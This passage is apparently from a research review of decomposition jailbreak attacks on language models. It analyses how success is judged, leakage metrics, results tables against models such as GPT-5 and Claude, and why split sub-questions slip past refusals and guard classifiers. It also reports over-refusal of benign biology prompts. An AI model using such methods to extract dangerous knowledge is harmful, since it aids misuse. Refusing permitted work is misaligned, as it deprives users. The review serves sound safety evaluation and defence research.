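Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and the results vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. HarmBench's classifier found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless according to the human majority. Three small general-purpose models found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies, so a success rate based on one of these judges could be far too low.

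Newer judges can do better, but they still have to be checked on the kind of text they will score. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a DeepSeek V4 Flash judge that counted only the top score of five as a success agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 replies and with another on 96. *ATTCK-R* (2026) found more varied results when it compared three judges with labels from two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The judges' F1 scores, which penalise both missed violations and false alarms, were 86%, 66% and 62%.

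For CKA-Agent, ten doctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science rated 40 texts. Five saw only the request and the text, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.52. The other five could also read the judge's reasoning, and their ratings correlated at 0.90. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is well calibrated and that its reasoning made up for the raters' lack of knowledge in fields such as chemistry and biology. It seems at least as likely that raters who could not assess the chemistry themselves deferred to the judge's explanation. The 0.52 figure is more informative because only those raters judged independently.

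Even perfect agreement between the judge and human raters would not show that the answers are correct, because the raters, like the judge, mostly assess whether a text looks like a harmful and usable answer. Chan and colleagues state that they follow HarmBench in putting the relevance of information ahead of its correctness. The rubric for CKA-Agent covers detail, specificity, completeness and whether someone could use the text to cause harm, but it does not require the judge to verify any facts. A procedure with the right structure but a wrong quantity in one step can easily get full marks and still fail when someone tries it.

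This matters more for decomposition than for many other attacks because the composer turns fragments into fluent, complete text, which is what these rubrics reward. If the fragments leave a gap, the composer can fill it with a plausible guess that the judge may not detect. The 96% on Claude Haiku 4.5 is good evidence that the attack reliably produces detailed text on the forbidden subject, but it doesn't measure how often that text is correct.

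### Newer target models

The newest target in these three studies is Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025 as the small model in Anthropic's range, so their success rates don't cover models from about the past year. Refusal training has improved since then. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the two models that followed them. But better resistance to single prompts is weak evidence that the newer models would resist decomposition better, because Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused nearly all plain requests and rewritten prompts from PAIR, and this did little to stop either decomposition attack.

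More recent decomposition experiments use other measures. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, four judge models compare the final answers obtained from two targets and choose the answer that would help more with the harmful goal. This requires no threshold for success, but it only ranks the targets and does not show what share of requests were fulfilled. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a much newer target, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its tasks are for agents acting in a simulated environment. It scores them by checking whether the environment changed in the ways a successful attack requires, so its results are not comparable with a judge's rating of a text.

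## Success measured against known answers

A multiple-choice test with an answer key can be scored without a judge. When the attack ends, the composer picks one of the listed options and a program compares its letter with the key, so a wrong answer is marked wrong however fluent the reasoning behind it. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, argue for the same approach in medical tests because a judge adds a second, unaccountable model to the scoring.

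With an answer key, researchers can also easily test the attacker model on the same questions without help, which gives them a baseline for misuse uplift. They can also measure the jailbreak tax, the accuracy lost when a model is jailbroken. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it for ordinary jailbreaks, using biosecurity and mathematics questions and models set up to refuse them. The jailbroken answers were significantly less accurate under every kind of refusal training tested. The loss was not consistently larger on harder questions, and for two attacks, PAIR and TAP, it was largest on grade-school arithmetic.

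### What a correct letter leaves out

The usual source of questions is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a model with a low score therefore probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps.

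A single question also leaves out most of the planning, because its writer has already worked out what the attacker needs to know. It cannot test tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. It is also a poor measure of success on long procedures, where small error rates compound. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step procedure correctly only about 35% of the time.

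The options also help the attacker. A multiple-choice version of the Vienna example would have supplied the four candidate cities at the start, and a blind guess would have been right a quarter of the time. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models used clues in the options to answer without seeing the question. Choosing the correct letter is therefore easier than producing the answer without options, though a correct letter is still good evidence that the content is right.

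### Leakage on flagged WMDP questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested their attack on the WMDP questions that a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled unsafe. These made up about 3% of the biology questions (35) and 16% of the chemistry questions (64). The target was Llama 3.1 70B. The same guard model checked the target's inputs and outputs, and a smaller model checked the inputs for jailbreaks. The researchers ran the attack five times per question.

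They measured success by the attacker model's confidence in the correct option, which they read from the probabilities it assigned to the four answers. Let *p*_before be that probability before the attack and *p*_after the probability once the attacker model has the target's answers. The obvious measure of information gained is the logarithm of their ratio, but this treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, so both score ln 9, or about 2.20. An attacker who ends up 90% sure of the right answer can use it, while one who ends up 0.9% sure will almost certainly choose something else. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply by the final probability and call the result impermissible information leakage:

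leakage = *p*_after × ln(*p*_after / *p*_before)

- From 0.1 to 0.9, leakage is 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98.
- From 0.001 to 0.009, it is 0.009 × ln 9 ≈ 0.02.

An attacker model that starts with a blind guess of 0.25 and becomes certain of the correct answer scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

The baseline was PAIR, the prompt-rewriting jailbreak. The table shows the estimated mean leakage with standard errors, and the average number of times the guard flagged something per attack.

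| Attack | Attacker model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

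Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons and triggered fewer flags. With Llama as the attacker model, the difference in leakage is clear in both biology (*p* = 0.0055) and chemistry (*p* = 0.0004). With Mistral, it is less clear in biology (*p* = 0.034) and not statistically significant in chemistry (*p* = 0.317). The paper's summary that decomposition "significantly outperforms PAIR" therefore holds for three of the four comparisons.

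Glukhov and colleagues suggest that decomposition did better because it gains some information from every exchange, whereas PAIR needs a single prompt that both passes the guard and gets a clear answer to the forbidden question. The experiment made this especially hard because the same guard selected the questions and protected the target, so any prompt that stayed close to the original question was likely to fail.

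The leakage figures are hard to translate into correct answers. If every question started from a blind guess and improved equally, a mean of 0.95 would mean that confidence rose from 25% to about 81%. But a few questions with very low starting probabilities can raise the mean a lot, since going from 0.01 to 0.9 scores 4.05. The measure also penalises lost confidence only lightly. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 scores −0.22, so an attack that raised one question from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered another from 0.9 to 0.1 would have a mean leakage of 0.88, even though the attacker model's average confidence had not changed. It would have been useful to report accuracy before and after the attack as well.

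The attack also ran only on questions where the attacker model's initial answers were noticeably uncertain. This excludes questions it already answered correctly with high confidence, where there was nothing to gain, but also those it answered incorrectly with high confidence.

### Whether models refuse WMDP questions at all

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), argue that WMDP is a poor test of misuse because leading models rarely refuse its questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. Decomposition also scored lower on WMDP biology than asking the target directly, so the attack would have been counterproductive against an unguarded target.

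This objection limits what the leakage experiment can establish. Its questions were forbidden because a guard model flagged them, and its results show that decomposition gets information past such a guard. They provide little evidence about whether it also gets past a target's own refusals.

The objection is weaker as a claim about the knowledge itself. Epifantsev and colleagues gave WMDP questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, first as multiple-choice questions and also as open questions with the options removed. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Llama refused many of the open versions, often in more than five of ten attempts, while Qwen refused far fewer. The models were about as accurate on the questions they refused in open form as on the ones they never refused.

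The instruction to reply with a letter accounted for much of the difference, because it led the models to choose an answer partway through their internal computation, before a refusal had developed. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter, the model's probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This supports their explanation, though the probability remained low.

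So the 99.9% figure for the two Claude models may partly reflect the multiple-choice format, and the models might refuse some of the same questions in open-ended form. Nobody in these two studies tested that. But Brown and colleagues later wrote multiple-choice questions that several leading models refuse, so the format doesn't prevent refusals in general.

### Fifty questions that strong models refuse

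Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), generates questions that are hard for a weak model, refused by a strong safety-trained one, and answerable by a strong model willing to try. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. Three strong models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, answer each question. It stays only if all three agree.
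3. The question stays only if Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses it.
4. Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, attempt it. It stays only if at least four of five attempts are wrong.

In the main text, 4,800 candidate questions were reduced to 4,042 after the second step, 1,227 after the third and 50 biology questions at the end. An appendix instead describes three rounds totalling 7,500 candidates, from which 57 questions remained before Brown and colleagues removed seven near-duplicates. By either count, about 1% or fewer of the candidates were kept.

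The last step removed about 96% of the questions that had passed the others. This means the weaker models were right in at least two of five attempts on most of the questions that Claude refused and strong models agreed on. The final 50 are useful for measuring uplift because they are unusual.

No expert wrote or checked the answer key. An answer counts as correct if it matches the one on which the three strong models agreed, and one of those models also wrote the questions. Brown and colleagues offer indirect support for the key. Across ten models that rarely refuse, the rank correlation with general ability on biology tests was 0.94 for BSD scores but only 0.11 for WMDP biology scores. This is reassuring about the questions' difficulty, but strong models could also agree because they share the same mistakes. BSD scores are best read as a measure of how often an attack recovers the answers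 strong models would give if they did not refuse.

### Results on seven target models

Qwen2.5-7B served as both decomposer and composer. The decomposer received the question along with a list of answer options, which an attacker with a real task would not have. It could therefore write sub-questions that checked the options one at a time.

Each attack could call the target at most twelve times per question. The comparison included three single-prompt jailbreaks (one was PAIR) and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. The last column shows results for an improved decomposer that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless questions.

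| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Decomposition, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
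| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, and no jailbreak did better than 18.7%, but decomposition reached 45.3%, or 50.6% with the improved decomposer. This pattern resembles the judge-scored results for CKA-Agent, where decomposition had its largest advantage on the targets that best resisted rewritten prompts.

The best jailbreak beat ordinary decomposition on all six of the other targets. The improved version of decomposition beat the best jailbreak on GPT-4o and o3, roughly tied with it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lost to it on the remaining three. Picking the best of four jailbreaks for each target somewhat favors the jailbreaks. But the twelve-call limit also put them at a disadvantage, since it left PAIR only two rounds of rewriting, and PAIR had to use the same 7-billion-parameter attacker model.

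All four jailbreaks scored higher than either form of decomposition on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. If a target answers the whole question, its answer will probably be better than one a small composer assembles from fragments.

Small differences in the table mean little because, with 50 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. That error is much too small to explain the gap of 27 points or more between decomposition and the jailbreaks on GPT-5, but it could explain the three-point lead on GPT-4o. The paper also states that o3 refuses over 90% of BSD questions when asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with o3 answering 31.3% of them correctly.

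Decomposition also helped the attacker in two smaller experiments. In the first, Brown and colleagues used the same method to make 15 cybersecurity questions, a set so small that each question changes accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points. In the second, they wrote 126 easier biology questions for smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, accuracy rose from 40% with direct questions to 84% with decomposition, and to 87% when the attacker also jailbroke any sub-question that the target refused. GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, did much worse when used alone on the full question and often produced meaningless or incorrect answers.

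### How much GPT-5 contributed

Brown and colleagues say decomposition improves performance by nearly 50%, which is about the gap between GPT-5's 1.3% and the improved attack's 50.6%. That gap differs from the misuse uplift, which they define by subtracting the weak model's score.

The 1.3% score is below the 25% expected from random guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The same scoring method can understate a capable model's ability on harmless tests. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when refusals counted as errors, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. An attacker whom GPT-5 refuses is not limited to a score of 1.3%, since the attacker model can answer the question itself.

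One of the paper's ablations supplies the right baseline. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions, answered them itself and composed the final answer, with no strong model involved. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of sub-questions. With the improved decomposer the range was 29.6% to 32.4%, so better sub-questions did not help when Qwen had to answer them. With twelve sub-questions, the two versions scored 30.4% and 30.0%. The uplift from GPT-5 is then:

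- ordinary decomposition: 45.3 − 30.4 ≈ 15 points
- improved decomposition: 50.6 − 30.0 ≈ 21 points

The improved attack's uplift is between 17 and 23 percentage points across the whole range of baselines, or about ten more correct answers out of 50.

The choice of baseline also changes which targets appear most useful to an attacker. The table below uses the improved attack and takes 30% as the score the attacker model gets on its own.

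| Target model | Gain over asking the target directly | Gain over the attacker model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 points | 16 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 points | 36 points |
| GPT-4o | 32 points | 44 points |
| o3-mini | 4 points | 51 points |
| o3 | 38 points | 39 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 points | 52 points |
| GPT-5 | 49 points | 21 points |

GPT-5 has the second-largest gain in the first column but the second-smallest in the second column. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gave the attacker the most help, but the attacker could have got most of it by asking directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly, gave the least. Their safety training did not stop decomposition, but it seems to have limited what the attacker gained. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so the composer often had to work with missing answers.

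The multiple-choice format slightly understates the uplift, because lucky guesses raise the baseline more than they raise the attack's score. Suppose the composer knows some answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. A score of 50.6% then corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers, and 30% to knowing about 7%, a difference of 27 points. However, an attacker with a more capable open model would start from a higher baseline, and Brown and colleagues generally found smaller gains with such models.

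GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest target in these experiments, and some later models refuse far more biology. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA questions, while GPT-5 refused none. Of the refused questions, 92.3% came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. A decomposer is likely to ask about basic science when it splits up a biological task. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of biology research prompts, including 91.7% of the benign ones, though only twelve prompts were benign, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1% of the same research prompts. A decomposition attack on biology would probably gain much less from these Claude models than it did from GPT-5. If the target refused every sub-question, the composer would have only the attacker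 model's own knowledge, which was enough to score about 30% in the BSD experiment.

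## Why the sub-questions are answered

Target models often refuse a request but answer its parts. Researchers offer three explanations. Ordinary users ask many of the same questions, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time cannot tell which ones come from an attacker. Models trained to refuse, and guard models, may react to signs of intent in the wording, which sub-questions lack. Models may also fail to connect the sub-questions even when all of them appear in one conversation. More than one explanation can apply to the same attack, but each calls for a different remedy. For example, better training could make a safeguard less dependent on wording, but it could not help the safeguard distinguish an attacker's question from an identical one asked by an ordinary user.

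### Questions that ordinary users also ask

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tests this explanation with programming tasks in cybersecurity. Each task has a harmful overall purpose and needs two to six separate pieces of code. Two commercial models refused all 491 candidate tasks when given each one whole. The attacker model, a version of Qwen3.5 35B that does not refuse requests, then requested each piece of code in a separate conversation. For 262 tasks, the target model's code passed automatic tests, both as separate pieces and when assembled. The other 229 were excluded because some of the code did not work.

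Language models then wrote requests for the same pieces of code in innocent contexts. A request counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. The main experiments used the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten innocent requests. These tasks need 365 pieces of code and have 11,393 innocent requests in total.

These numbers can be used to estimate how many innocent requests would be refused if a filter blocked the pieces. Suppose the filter could tell exactly which piece of code each request was for. It could stop a task by blocking every request for one of its pieces, and it would refuse the fewest innocent requests by choosing the piece that has the fewest. Stopping all 91 tasks this way would turn away 17.5% of the innocent requests. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest such refusals would turn away 2.2%.

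Blocking this code would do little harm if few honest programmers need it. The benchmark shows that an honest programmer could need it, but not how many do, because language models wrote the innocent requests. A provider can also decide to block requests even when that turns away many honest users, as Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of benign biology prompts suggest.

### Signs of intent in the wording

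Research outside decomposition provides some evidence that refusals depend on wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed the overtly harmful wording from AdvBench requests while keeping their aim, and the mean attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rewriting also changed the setting of the requests, so wording may not account for the whole increase.

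The opposite error, refusing a harmless input, also occurs. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), adding a single word common in attacks to a harmless input raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words had no such effect. That study tested defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, so its results are only a rough guide to ordinary refusals.

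Brown and colleagues looked for a similar pattern inside a model. They ran several kinds of prompts through Llama 3 8B and recorded its activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute. The prompts included BSD questions, which strong models refuse, and WMDP questions, which they almost always answer. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, jailbreak prompts fell near the refused questions, while sub-questions fell mostly near the answered ones. Splitting a question into more parts made the sub-questions look more benign.

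This fits the idea that the signal behind a refusal disappears when the request is split, but the map is weak evidence for it. Llama 3 8B was not one of the seven models that Brown and colleagues attacked, and a two-dimensional map discards most of the information in the activations. The map also can't separate differences in perceived harm from differences in style. Jailbreak prompts may lie near the refused questions simply because many of them contain the refused question, while sub-questions are plain questions like those in WMDP.

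In the same paper, Brown and colleagues measured how well a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, could detect the attacks from single prompts. They gave it sub-questions derived from BSD questions, which they labelled unsafe, and sub-questions derived from WMDP questions, which they labelled safe. They then did the same with jailbreak prompts. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

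| Llama Guard 3 | Sub-questions | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The released classifier did little better than guessing on sub-questions. Training it on a fifth of the prompts improved detection of both attacks, but sub-questions remained much harder to catch than jailbreaks.

The rise from 0.60 to 0.76 helps to distinguish the explanations. If the two sets of sub-questions had been indistinguishable, the score would have been near 0.5 even after training. The sub-questions from refused questions therefore differed detectably from the others, and the released classifier missed most of that difference. However, BSD questions are more dangerous and more difficult than WMDP ones, so the trained classifier may have learned to recognise topic, difficulty or style rather than harmful intent.

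A sub-question was labeled unsafe because of the question it came from, even if its own content was harmless, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be reasonable judgments. The safe prompts also came from a test about dangerous subjects. Attack sub-questions might be easier to pick out among everyday requests for recipes and essays than among other questions about pathogens.

A classifier with scores in this range is hard to use alone because attacks are rare. In one test, 1 in 100 prompts belonged to an attack, and Brown and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of the attack prompts. Only 1.5% of the flagged prompts came from an attack, compared with 1% if the classifier had flagged prompts at random. It would have flagged about 60 of every 100 prompts.

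Complete attacks show a similar contrast. Wei and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with several defences placed in front of it. Llama Guard 3 substantially reduced the success of attacks that rewrite a harmful prompt, such as PAIR and TAP, but did much less against the three-agent attack and CKA-Agent. Rewording each incoming prompt generally offered only modest protection. Circuit Breaker, a model trained to disrupt internal activity associated with harmful output, was the most effective defence against CKA-Agent, though they still considered its protection inadequate. Because it did better than a guard that labels the text, some sub-questions may carry a harmful signal that standard guard models don't detect.

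Tests on agents support the same conclusion. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found refusal rates of only 1.84% to 6.19% on split tasks, and suggests that safety training depends on the whole request appearing in one prompt.

### When the target has the whole conversation

Wei and colleagues also tested a version of CKA-Agent that sends each sub-question together with all the earlier questions and answers on the same branch, which is the line of questioning the attack is currently following. It leaves out material from other branches.

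The table shows the share of the 126 HarmBench requests on which the attack fully succeeded. The last two columns show how many more requests the attack fulfilled than the attacker model alone, which fulfilled 98.

| Target model | Separate conversations | One conversation | Gain over attacker alone, separate | Gain over attacker alone, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.1% | 24 | 18 |
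| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 96.0% | 24 | 23 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 97.6% | 78.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23 | 14 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to combine information across turns and that alignment training doesn't teach them to do so. They describe GPT-oss as only marginally more resistant when the history is visible, but the attack's success rate against it fell by 19 percentage points. The attack then fulfilled 99 requests, a gain of just one over the attacker model working without a target. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the gain shrank by more than a third. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected. These gains are differences between totals, so they don't show which requests the target helped with.

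On the StrongREJECT requests, the success rate fell from 98.2% to 84.6% for GPT-oss and by less than two points for each of the other three models. The conclusion that models miss intent spread across sub-questions therefore fits the Gemini models better than GPT-oss.

The attack on GPT-oss mostly became less complete instead of failing outright. On HarmBench, the judge rated 16.7% of the final texts as partial successes, up from 1.6%, while refusals rose only from 0% to 1.6%. GPT-oss may have declined some of the later questions or answered them more cautiously. The judge rated only the composer's final text, so the ratings can't show whether or when GPT-oss began treating the questions as suspicious.

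A high success rate does not directly measure how often the target missed the intent. The attacker model can fulfil most of these requests without help, so an attack could still be counted as a success even if the target identified the purpose and stopped answering. A target might also infer a likely purpose and still treat each question as acceptable. A more direct test would stop the conversation after each answer and ask the target what the user was trying to achieve.

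A visible conversation history can also help the attacker. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested how models respond when users openly persist with a harmful request after a refusal. All the models became substantially more likely to comply as the conversation continued. Nearly all responses were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh message. The paper suggests that once a model begins to accommodate a harmful aim, its own earlier answers make further compliance more likely. Decomposition attacks differ because they conceal their aim, but the result is a reason to doubt that more context alone makes a model safer.

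### How often targets refuse sub-questions

Models sometimes decline sub-questions too. In the BSD biology experiment, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, compared with 1% and 3% of the original questions when asked directly. With twelve sub-questions, the composer would have received about six answers from GPT-5 and five from Claude.

These rates suggest that the sub-questions are not simply harmless questions that anyone might ask. This may be partly because each sub-question has to make sense alone, so the decomposer must carry over context from the original question, and this context can reveal the subject. The decomposer was also a small model, and Claude had refused all of the original questions.

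*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* reports much higher compliance. Its 600 harmful intents cover twelve fields, from bioterrorism to cheating in exams. The decomposer produced five questions for each intent, reworded in neutral terms, so each of the eight target models gave 3,000 responses. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified each response as an answer without a refusal, a partial refusal, or an outright refusal, which gave nothing useful.

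| Target model | No refusal | Partial refusal | Outright refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.57% | 1.23% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.80% | 4.47% | 0.73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.73% | 4.10% | 1.17% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94.63% | 3.50% | 1.87% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.60% | 11.20% | 3.20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.93% | 8.70% | 5.37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.97% | 19.23% | 1.80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 83.97% | 4.97% | 11.07% |
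| All eight | 89.65% | 7.17% | 3.18% |

In both the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models refused more sub-questions outright. The smallest models may answer more readily because they are worse at recognising what an answer could be used for, although developers may also train models of different sizes differently.

GPT-5's 48.3% here and GPT-5.2's 79% or more come from different experiments, so the gap doesn't mean that the newer model is more permissive. Brown and colleagues used only biosecurity questions and had no separate step to make the sub-questions neutral. The GPT-5.2 experiment included many fields in which models are generally less strict. Its "no refusal" category also covers vague and incomplete answers, so 79% is not the share of questions that GPT-5.2 answered well. The judge was shown the original harmful intent, which could have affected how it sorted borderline answers.

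### What the composer gets from a refusal

A partial refusal can be almost as useful to the attacker as a full answer. In the Vienna example, suppose the target declines to identify the city but mentions that the powers met on the Danube. The attacker model discards the refusal and stores "Danube", as it would after a full answer. A reply that mentioned only "a large European river" would have eliminated fewer cities. The protection therefore depends on which details the reply leaves out, not on whether it includes a warning.

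In one example from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, a sub-question from a real request still named a deceptive purpose after the rewording step. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright. GPT-5.2 declined to help with the deception, then listed what matters in the legitimate version of the same activity. Gemma 3 1B answered without refusing. GPT-5.2's list could help an honest user, but a composer could apply much of it to the original purpose.

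With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that allows general guidance in place of a flat refusal. Decomposition is a difficult problem for this training because general guidance may be harmless as an answer to one question and still fill a gap in a larger plan. GPT-5.2's high rate of partial refusals is consistent with the training, though the experiment doesn't test the cause.

An outright refusal gives the composer no answer to use. If DeepSeek-Chat's refusals were spread randomly across questions, about 44% of its five-question sets would lose at least one answer (1 − 0.8893⁵). For GPT-5.2, it would be about 9%. Refusals probably cluster instead on the most suspicious intents, so fewer sets would lose answers, but those that did would lose more.

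The final texts fit this account. GPT-5.2 refused more sub-questions in total than DeepSeek-Chat, about 21% compared with 16%, yet in comparisons the texts composed from its answers were judged more helpful for the harmful goal. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* attributes DeepSeek-Chat's weaker results partly to its outright refusals. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary refusals within a single model.

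The setup also made outright refusals especially damaging to the attack. The composer was instructed to use only the target's answers and to report when they were not enough. Other composers can fill a gap from their own knowledge, and an adaptive attack can replace a refused question with a different one.

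## How far the attacker's skill at decomposing limits the attack

A target model answers only the sub-questions it is given, so the attacker has to know what to ask. Wei and colleagues argue that this makes static decomposition close to self-defeating. An attacker who can split a specialised task into the right steps probably knows enough to do it without the target, while one who needs the target's help doesn't know enough to write the questions.

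Jones and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an adversary who can already produce a forbidden text could "misuse" any model by having it copy the text, so the attack is only interesting if the adversary is limited in some way. They named two such limits. The adversary may have to fix one strategy in advance for every task, or the task may be beyond any human. Automated attacks mostly fall under the first, since no expert plans how each request is split.

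### Asking and answering are different skills

Knowing what to ask usually takes less knowledge than knowing the answer, which partly resolves the puzzle. In the Vienna example, the attacker model's task required knowing that a latitude would narrow down the candidates, but not what the latitude was.

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) used harmless questions to test how separate the skill of splitting a question is from the skill of answering it. GPT-3.5 split questions into at most three parts, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Vicuna 13B, to imitate the splits. They trained another copy of Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. The scores below are for school mathematics, questions about a passage of text, and questions that combine two facts.

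| Who splits | Who answers | Mathematics | Passages | Two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

After training, the small model split questions about as well as the large one but was still far worse at answering them. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting is a fairly abstract skill that a few demonstrations can teach, while answering needs a large store of knowledge. However, a question like "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" obviously requires two ages. A specialised procedure may have steps that an outsider doesn't know exist, and these questions don't test whether a model can identify such steps.

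Studies of human novices suggest that lack of skill limits attackers somewhat on specialised tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience hard biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve them. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the people using them. The participants may have had trouble judging the models' answers and following them up. Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Nor does difficulty in finding the right initial questions, since participants could have given the models the problems whole.

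In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, access to models helped novices get further through the protocols but did not raise the share who finished. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. An attacker model could check the answers and choose the next question for them, if it is good enough at both.

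### More and better sub-questions

Brown and colleagues found that accuracy on their BSD biology test rose with the number of sub-questions when Mixtral 8x22B was the attacker and GPT-4.1 was the target. However, GPT-4.1 was an easy source of correct answers because it had helped produce both the test's questions and its answer key.

More sub-questions can help by covering more of the original problem and by leaving the attacker with more answers when the target refuses some. GPT-5, for example, answered only about half of the sub-questions it received. Extra computation is a less likely cause, because splitting lowered accuracy on WMDP questions, which the target answers willingly. Also, when Qwen2.5-7B answered its own sub-questions on the BSD test, its accuracy stayed around 30% however many there were.

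In the split-prompt attack with pictures, by contrast, Chen and colleagues stopped at three pieces because more brought no gain. The target in that attack receives the whole request, so extra pieces can only disguise it further. In a decomposition attack, each extra piece can also yield information.

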